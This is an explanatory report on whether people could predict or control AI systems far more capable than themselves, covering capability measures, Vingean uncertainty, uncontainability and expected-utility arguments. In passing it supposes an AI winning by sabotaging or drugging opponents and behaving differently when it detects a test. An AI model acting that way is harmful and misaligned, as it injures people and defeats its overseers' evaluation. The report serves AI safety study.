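# Predicting and controlling AI systems far more capable than humans

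## What "far more capable than humans" means and how it is measured

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, want to know what people could predict about such a system and what they could make it do. Because nobody has built one, researchers reason from idealised models, especially an agent that always chooses rationally and an agent that knows everything. They also measure existing systems, some of which already beat every human at particular tasks.

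### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point.

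In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creative work in science. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar definition, which requires the machine to think far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

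*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a much stronger notion. Its superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computation, memory and bandwidth, and is limited only by the laws of physics.

These definitions differ in which tasks they cover and whom the machine has to beat. No machine can meet Good's definition if "all" is taken literally, because a competent human already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, avoids this problem by requiring performance that is either far above every human's or the best possible. Bostrom's "virtually all" is weaker, because it allows people to stay ahead in a few domains. Good compares the machine with any single person, while Yudkowsky requires its estimates to be at least as good as those of every human group. That is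 a harder standard, since a machine could outthink each living scientist but not all of them working together.

Only limits carry over from the more capable agents in these definitions to the less capable ones. If an agent with unlimited cognition cannot predict something, then, as Heninger and Johnson point out, nothing less intelligent can predict it either. But showing that the unlimited agent could do something does not show that a machine in a data centre could, and much loose talk about superintelligence makes this mistake.

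From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" in the middle sense, to mean a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks but is still limited by physics and finite computation. Those limits should not reassure anyone much. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a supernova, which is extremely hot even though its heat is finite.

The definitions don't specify how the machine is better. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises three ways that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. With enough time, an observer could in principle follow each step of a speed superintelligence's work,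 but extra time may not help them follow a quality superintelligence.

### A ladder of models

Much of the reasoning about very capable systems moves between five models, often without notice.

1. A human-level system performs about as well as people do, better in some places and worse in others.
2. A system that is superhuman in one domain adds a reliable win over every human there, and may be useless elsewhere.
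3. A superintelligence extends that lead to nearly all cognitive tasks.
4. A perfectly rational agent adds faultless choice: given its beliefs and its goals, it never takes a worse option when a better one is open to it.
5. An omniscient agent adds knowledge of every fact, every consequence of those facts and the whole future.

Picturing these levels as a ladder is useful but slightly misleading, because human-level, superhuman and superintelligent systems are defined by comparison with people, while rationality and omniscience are ideals defined without reference to them. A tic-tac-toe program that never errs is perfectly rational within its game but threatens nobody. A superintelligence could make many mistakes, as long as humans make more and worse ones. Heninger and Johnson's agent falls between superintelligence and omniscience because it can think without limit but has to work from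 imperfect measurements.

The human-relative part also has finer steps, which do not always come in order. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, illustrates them with board games. Home computers played chess about as well as a strong amateur in 1991, and by 2006 the machine always won. Around 2016 it was becoming "efficient", meaning that human advice no longer improved its play, although the entry notes that it lacks a good source for that date. In checkers, programs had reached optimal play by 2007. I. J. Good had expected a lasting partnership in chess, in which the machine supplied speed and accuracy and the man supplied imagination, but on Arbital's dating it lasted about half a century.

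Efficiency is the step people most often assume without checking. A system is efficient relative to us in a domain if we cannot foresee any systematic error in its estimates or choices there. A system can beat humans without being efficient. Arbital's entry allows for a program whose play shocks human masters but that still occasionally makes a move they can see is wrong.

A stronger objection is that AI capability does not rise along a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the familiar scheme in which narrow AI is followed by general AI at about the human level, and then by superintelligence. Arbital's entry likewise advises against the phrase "human-level AI", because it suggests a machine with a human balance of talents, about as good at arithmetic as at conversation, and no such machine has appeared. The scheme works better as a list of assumptions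 an argument might rest on than as a forecast of the order in which systems will arrive.

### Measuring the gap inside one domain

Capability, then, is always capability at something. Where the something is a game, a good measure of the gap exists. The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player's rating is *g* points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

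expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A gap of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a gap of 800 raises it to 1/1.01, or 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. At a gap of 800, the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games.

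The formula assumes that a single number captures strength. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, the formula predicts that A will score 0.99 against C, even if the two have never played. That prediction fails if C knows a trick that works on A. Direct matches also stop being informative when the gap is large. The weaker side would probably score nothing in a hundred games whether the gap was 1,200 points or 1,600, so telling those gaps apart requires opponents of intermediate strength. Chess engines mostly play other engines, so subtracting a grandmaster's rating from an engine's does not give a reliable measure of the gap between them.

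All of this depends on contests that have an undisputed result and that players can repeat many times under the same rules. Running a company or a research programme happens once, over years, with no opponent in the same position and no referee. Developers can ask people to vote between two systems' answers and compute ratings from the votes, but these ratings measure what voters like. A voter who cannot tell a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one adds no information about which system is better at proofs.

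### Time horizons, and where they stop working

The best-known substitute uses tasks instead of opponents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, runs the AI agent several times on each task, and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as Elo's, to success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

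The time horizon is easy to misread. It doesn't measure how long a system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the organisation's current figures, notes that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

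On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, a tester needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The current suite has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and the estimate is an extrapolation based on the assumed shape of the curve.

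The human times are also noisy. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. A measured horizon above 16 hours therefore shows that a model has reached the top of the scale, but very little about how far past it the model is.

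Longer tasks would raise the scale's limit, but each doubling of the horizon would double the hours that someone has to spend on each new task. The scale also cannot include tasks that no human can finish, because they have no human completion time, even though such tasks would most clearly distinguish a superintelligence.

For anyone who hopes to control a system, high reliability matters more than 50% reliability, but the method measures it even less well. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and each faulty task in the set would change the result substantially.

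### Where systems stand in late 2026

AI systems have been far more capable than humans at chess and Go for years. According to Arbital's entry, Go players used to think they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play, but after DeepMind's program AlphaGo appeared, they guessed three or four. In software, machine learning and cybersecurity, the best models now finish many self-contained tasks that take a skilled professional a working day or longer.

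Time horizons are much shorter in some domains outside software. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because the models' vision is poor. It gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, though that model dates from September 2025, which is old by the standards of the field. METR also found similar exponential growth in the domains that lag. If horizons in a lagging domain double every seven months, a factor of 40 to 100 amounts to a delay of three to four years, and faster doubling would shorten it. Performance on messy work also drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes an automatic test.

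The people quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, in September 2026, disagreed about how far away superintelligence is, though none claimed it had arrived. Max Tegmark of MIT said that people are getting very close to being outsmarted. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to fully match them. METR's measurements show uneven capabilities across domains, which supports Mitchell's point about generality. They do not support an estimate of decades, since capabilities in the lagging domains are growing too. A system can also surpass its supervisors in the domain where they are supervising it without surpassing humans in every domain.

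### Predicting, explaining and controlling

A club player facing a chess engine rated 800 points above her cannot predict its moves, but she can be 99% confident that she will lose. The Elo formula behind that estimate uses only the two ratings and no information about chess moves. Predicting a system's actions is a different ability from predicting its results, and people lose the ability to predict actions early as systems become more capable. According to Arbital's entry, even a program clearly weaker than its operators can surprise them with a particular tactic while its overall results match their expectations.

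After the game, the player may be able to explain why a strange rook move won, even though she could not have predicted it. Sometimes people cannot explain a solution even after seeing it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. The blueprint is complete, but the reader cannot recognise it as a way to cool a room because it relies on physical laws that nobody has discovered yet.

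Control means making a system do what one wants, or at least being able to stop it. None of these guarantees control, and control does not always require them. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. The club player understands almost nothing of the engine's play, yet she can close the laptop at any time because the engine's moves affect only the board. Yudkowsky makes the same point with tic-tac-toe: a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human by the rules, but if it had a strong goal of winning a game played in the real world, it might sabotage the human instead.

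## Predicting what a system will achieve without predicting what it will do

A club chess player may be unable to guess an engine's next move but confident that she will lose. AI-safety writers use the term Vingean uncertainty for this combination of being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take and being confident of the result. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with an anecdote in which the editor John Campbell rejected the story because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* explains that an author who really knew how a much smarter character would think would have to be that smart too.

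Vinge concluded that nobody can extrapolate past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that people can often predict what a smarter agent will achieve, even though they cannot predict exactly what it will do.

### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move it made could have played as well as it did, by playing the moves they predicted. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. But they knew that its search favoured moves leading towards won positions, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

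The difference can be put in numbers. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose the program has 30 legal moves and an observer thinks they are equally likely. Her uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If she also gives the program a 99% chance of winning, her uncertainty about whether it will win is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. She is about sixty times more uncertain about the next move than about whether the program will win, even though she cannot predict the dozens of moves in between.

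That 99% applies to opponents like the club player. Against Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. A forecast with those proportions has 1.46 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three possible results. Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict against any opponent, but the result was predictable only when the gap in strength was large.

Unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of skill. If two players each choose at random among 30 equally likely moves, each move has 4.9 bits of uncertainty. Ignoring draws, the result has one bit, because either player is equally likely to win. If one of them plays a competent human instead, the result becomes predictable, because the random player will lose.

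Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) has a more careful version of this contrast. Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, imagines assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make in any position. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn he has the same expectations about the computer's next move as he would have about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

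An observer can assign the same odds to two players' moves and still forecast opposite results for them. Suppose every position in a simplified game offers two plausible moves, one sound and one losing, and the observer cannot tell which is which. He gives each move 50%, whoever is playing. A strong player finds the sound move every time, while a player who chooses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten such positions without a losing move. The observer's odds on each move leave out his belief that the strong player's choices depend on which move is sound, which he cannot work out himself. Arbital attributes this to the observer's lack of logical omniscience, which means he does not know everything that follows from what he knows. If he could calculate which move was sound, he would know the strong player's move in advance.

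The same thing happens outside games. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. If the route has 20 junctions with three choices at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. The passenger doesn't know which one the friend will take, but he is right to expect to reach the airport. He doesn't even need to know where the trip starts, whereas predicting the planets' future positions requires knowing their current ones.

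A reader of that essay replied that this is unremarkable, because a thermostat does the same. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is fair. A steady result reached by varying means is evidence that something is steering towards that result, but we can learn little from it about how intelligent the steering is.

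*The Futility of Intelligence* makes a different complaint, that people use "intelligence" as they once used "magic", as a word that can explain anything. The word would be empty if it ruled nothing out. But Yudkowsky's claim that Kasparov is better than a certain grandmaster does rule something out, even for someone who would guess the same moves for both men. It assigns more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won, so a run of losses would count against it, though it doesn't explain how he wins.

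### What the prediction assumes

The forecast that a stronger system will win depends on four assumptions: that the observer knows the system's goal, that the system is competent in the domain, that the domain is rich, and that the observer knows where the domain ends.

*Rich domain*, a draft entry on the idea, calls a domain rich to the extent that it meets two conditions. It has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to find all the best ones by searching, and people cannot easily use its known rules to rule out particular events. Chess on the board clearly meets only the first condition. It has too many lines of play for anyone to search, but people know exactly what the pieces can do, which makes it an unusually easy case for prediction.

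If the domain is not rich, the stronger system loses its advantage. A careful person already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so they can understand all of the system's moves, and its general ability no longer helps predict who will win.

When a system isn't competent, people can't predict its results, and its actions may be no easier to predict. A driver new to the city takes turns that are just as hard to guess, and he may miss the airport. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that an AI can surprise people while being less competent than they are, because it searches possibilities that humans handle badly. An observer who mistook its strangeness for skill would expect too much of it. People also have to establish competence separately in each domain. Judging by METR's time horizons, a strong record in programming would have been a poor guide to success at clicking through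 a website.

An observer who doesn't know the limits of a system's options loses the ability to predict its side effects. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real-world chess game that the rules of chess leave out, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent, or switching pieces while nobody is looking. An observer who knows the system's goal and trusts its competence can still predict that it will be recorded as the winner. She can no longer predict that the opponent will be well afterwards, because her predictions about everything except the win assumed that the system would act only on the board. *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than Go played purely as a formal game, because the physical setting adds more possibilities than Go's harder rules do.

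Predictions suffer most when the predictor doesn't know the system's goal. Suppose the club player thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has set the engine to lose on purpose, and that it achieves whichever goal it has 99% of the time. Her probability that it will win falls from 99% to 89%, and her uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to 0.49. If she thinks the two goals are equally likely, she can give it only a 50% chance of winning. A stronger engine would not make the result easier to predict, because it would only be better at reaching a goal she doesn't know.

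Bostrom suggested that knowing a superintelligence's goals might make the distant future fairly predictable, in a comment on Vinge quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He reasoned that people will create or become the first superintelligences, and so can influence their values. A system with great power over the world would then reshape it to fit those values. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what world each set would produce. This only works if the systems end up with the values their makers intend, and alignment research exists because many people doubt that they would.

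People can also try to infer an agent's goal from its results. If one short description covers what the agent's past actions have brought about, Arbital suggests treating it as a possible goal and expecting similar results in the future. But several goals can fit the same record. A driver who has gone to the airport every day for a year may be going for the cheap fuel next door, and observers won't find out until the fuel station closes. People can still infer something when they don't know the final goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could conclude that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

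### Strategies people cannot imagine or recognise

The observer may not know what options the system has, let alone which one it will choose. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game but easily containable outside it, where the novice knows that the program will not knock over the table. An agent can be uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer, but a less competent AI that searches in unfamiliar places can be uncontainable too.

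A strongly uncontainable agent has strategies that would not look promising to people even if they saw the exact plan, because the plan relies on facts they do not have. The medieval reader with the blueprint of an air conditioner was in this position. *Strong uncontainability* lists what such a reader lacks, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the knowledge that electricity can drive a compressor. The same reader could, however, have judged a clever plan to cool a house by diverting a stream through the living room.

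Whether people today are in a similar position depends on the domain. One argument that they are is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though they had the same kind of brain, and that it would be a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws. Another is that some domains are very rich, above all human psychology, where known ways of exploiting people were often surprising when they were discovered.

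Some domains, by contrast, seem to be well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This kind of limit is useful but easy to overstate, because it rules out one way of getting gold but leaves others open, such as buying it. *Strong uncontainability* also considers the Fermi paradox, the question of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Their absence would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, which is weak evidence that even the most powerful agents cannot do it. That evidence has hardly any bearing on what a system in a data centre could do to a power grid.

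### Efficiency relative to the observer

People often want to know whether a system will succeed and also whether it will do better than a plan or estimate of their own. The concept of relative efficiency addresses the second question. A system is efficient relative to an observer if it makes no systematic errors that the observer could foresee. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats a system's estimates and its choices separately.

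A superintelligence's estimates can be compared to the stock price of a large, heavily traded company. The price can be badly wrong and may crash next month, but an ordinary investor cannot reliably tell from public information which prices are about to move by 10%, because traders who could tell would already have bought or sold. The price is efficient relative to that investor even if it is inaccurate, and a company insider might still be able to predict how it will move. Similarly, a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that revealed the bias to them would also be available to the system, which could correct the estimate.

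For choices, Arbital uses the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow a plan that yields a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of a plan that yields two million. If the system is efficient relative to the listener, she should reject the prediction, unless the first plan is better than she thinks or her own is worse than she thinks. She should not conclude that the system will follow her plan, because it may have found an even better one. Efficiency therefore sets a minimum, but no maximum, on how well the system will do by its own goal.

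The stock-price comparison does not carry over to choices. Nobody knows how to make a market design a nuclear reactor that no engineer could improve on. Companies do make choices, but they are clearly not efficient, since share prices often jump when a company dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long thought a mistake. Arbital's best example is again a chess engine, which an ordinary player should treat as efficient because it will make no mistake she could recognise. A later section covers measurements of whether superhuman game programs meet that standard against experts.

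One commenter on Arbital's entry objected that very few arguments about superintelligence need to assume efficiency, because a system can be dangerous or economically transformative when it is smarter than people in only some ways, and nothing special happens when it becomes smarter in every way. The reply was that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but that it quickly answers anyone who forecasts that a very capable system will do something a person can see is foolish. Both points seem right, which makes the assumption useful for catching bad forecasts but a poor test of when to start worrying.

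Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence is efficient at everything, but the last step of the proof does not follow. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, so humans could never spot an error that it missed. A system can be better at finding errors overall and still miss some that humans find, just as a proofreader who catches 99 of every 100 errors may miss one that a proofreader who catches 60 would spot.

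### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy turned the reasoning about Deep Blue into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

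Yampolskiy's proof shows only that people will fail to predict at least one of a smarter agent's decisions, because the contradiction comes from assuming they can predict all of them. The article's later subtitle, as listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. Even a beginner can predict that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. Yampolskiy also says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. His proof would hold equally whether people could predict 10% or 99.9% of a system's actions, though the difference would matter a great deal in practice.

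Failing to predict an agent's every action is no evidence that the agent is smarter than the observer. Two equally strong chess players cannot predict all of each other's moves, because many positions have several good moves and each player makes their own mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that predicting an opponent exactly would require a model of the opponent's limitations and errors, which is more a problem of psychology than of chess.

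The argument also leaves room for predicting limits on what a system can do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata (simple grid-based computations) and found that they could predict some of them at a coarser level of description, even when the only way to get the full detail was to run every step.

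Yampolskiy concludes from this that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That would follow if safety meant foreseeing and approving each action, but a person can be safe from a system without knowing its next action, provided that every action available to it is harmless. Showing that every available action is harmless is hard in a complex domain, and the proof does not address that problem.

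### Running a copy

The proof also assumes that the person predicts by thinking. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all of its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

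A second computer solves that problem. Someone who has the program can run a copy with the same position and random numbers, and read off the move before the original makes it. She has predicted the move exactly without getting any better at chess. The proof can still be defended, because she and the copy together do play as well as Deep Blue. But it then shows only that unaided people cannot do what people with a copy can.

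Running a copy of the system is the most exact form of prediction available for a superintelligence, but it has limits. The copy must finish first, so either it runs faster or the original has to wait. It must also receive the same inputs, which is easy for a chess position and very hard for a system that reads live news and talks to thousands of people. No one can feed the copy next year's inputs today, so the method can predict what the system would do in a given situation, but not which situations it will meet. If the system can tell a test run from real use, its inputs differ between the two, and it may act differently.

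Even knowing the output may not help much. If a copy of the system produces plans for an unfamiliar machine, the observer knows what the original will propose but still can't tell what the machine does. She could let the copy build it to find out, but then the copy would have real effects on the world, which is the problem she was trying to avoid.

### Agency from the weaker observer's side

Someone who has a fast enough copy of a chess engine, and wants to predict only its moves, doesn't need to consider what the engine is trying to do. The alignment researcher Abram Demski builds a notion of agency on this observation. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He cannot predict her actions, so the best he can do is ask what would serve her goals and expect her to do at least that well. Demski calls the kind of agency Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency",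 and his *Meaning & Agency* (2023) treats optimisation as a type of it. On this account, people ascribe agency to something when they can predict its results better than its actions.

Vingean agency therefore depends on the observer. If Bob learned enough to calculate each of Alice's steps, she would no longer have Vingean agency from his perspective, even though she hadn't changed. Demski says ants have little of it from his perspective, because he knows how they find the food in his house. He still usually thinks of them as simply finding the food, since that takes less effort.

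Some readers saw no problem with agency that disappears on close inspection. Density is a good concept, even though someone who could track every molecule would not need it to predict that a helium balloon will rise. A more serious difficulty is that Bob may have to keep track of what a system knows, as well as what it wants, to predict it. He has no reason to track Alice's beliefs separately if he thinks she knows better about everything. When she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. But a system can be far more intelligent than Bob and still lack a fact he has, such as where he put the cheese this morning.

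Formal theories of rational choice mostly start from an agent's choices rather than its goal. They assume an observer who already knows every choice the agent would make, including choices it will never face, and give conditions under which those choices amount to the pursuit of a single goal.

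## The perfectly rational agent as a model

The best known of these theories is expected-utility theory. It describes an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed ranking of outcomes. People usually mean this agent, the expected-utility maximiser, when they call a hypothetical AI perfectly rational. If advanced AI systems come to behave like it, a large body of existing mathematics will apply to them. Philosophers and AI-safety researchers have argued for over fifteen years about whether advanced systems will behave this way.

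### Expected utility and its four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory through someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. She has two acts, taking it or leaving it, and there are two states of the world that she cannot control, rain or no rain. Each act in each state leads to an outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is

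EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability she gives each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much she values the outcome. Suppose she values staying dry with her hands free at 10, carrying an umbrella in any weather at 8, and getting wet at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10, or 7, so she takes it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it is worth 9, and she leaves it.

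In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries (gambles with known odds) are enough to derive such numbers and to justify multiplying them by probabilities.

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
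3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third thing to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so terrible that it outweighs everything else at any probability.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

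A traveller prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home. An observer assigns the coast a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then offers her either the mountains for certain or a gamble between the coast and home. The observer raises the odds of the coast until she has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at 70%, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. The observer can now predict that she will choose the mountains over a coin toss between the coast and home, without having seen her face that choice. A few choices determine all the others, which is why the theorem attracts people who want to predict an agent. She doesn't have to calculate anything, because the theorem covers any agent that chooses as if it had calculated utilities.

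### The money pump

The theorem does not prove that any real agent meets the conditions. The usual argument that a capable agent will meet them shows what happens to an agent that breaks them.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny. The agent accepts each offer, so it ends up with C again and is three pence poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost £30. Philosophers call this a money pump.

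An agent that sees all three offers coming can avoid this money pump. It knows that if it takes A it will then pay to go back to C, so it stops at B, having paid one penny for something it prefers to C. Philosophers have since built more elaborate pumps that also work on agents with foresight.

The same reasoning covers trade-offs as well as rankings. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her, she has lost three apples, because she traded oranges at a different rate each time.

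Yudkowsky also describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives by moving money from one to the other. If no such change would save more lives, his spending will look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, with possible exceptions for a few options too large for the budget. This is true even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of one.

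### From money pumps to a forecast about AI

Cases like these are the basis of a coherence argument. The conclusion is that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser can be led into a sure loss. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro turned this into a forecast in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives a simple reason for this. If the owners of a chess program also want it to play checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters when it can't play both, and a utility function can record that.

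Yudkowsky's version does not depend on self-improvement. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute because there are too many possibilities to compare, so a powerful machine may still have some circular preferences. But he argues that if a circle was too hard for the machine to avoid, people won't be able to see it either, so the machine will look coherent to them. This argument applies relative efficiency to preferences, and the example of the two proofreaders counts against it too.

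The forecast therefore depends on three claims, all of which critics have disputed. The first is that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to sure losses, the second is that capable systems avoid such losses, and the third is that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

### Preferences with gaps in them

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley finds that none of the theorems AI-safety writers cite states what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that if no alternative is better than a policy across the board, that policy maximises expected utility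 for some set of probabilities, but its proof assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley thinks capable agents could do without the completeness axiom, which says that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent offered two things has to end up with one of them, but it can lack a preference in two ways. Someone offered two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent between them, and would prefer either pot if it had one more dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more utility than the album, and the person would prefer it.

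There is a money pump for gaps as well. The owner of the egg may swap it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album. She has lost a dollar, but her preferences didn't require either trade, unlike those of the agent with circular preferences. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule blocks every pump of this kind and never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one.

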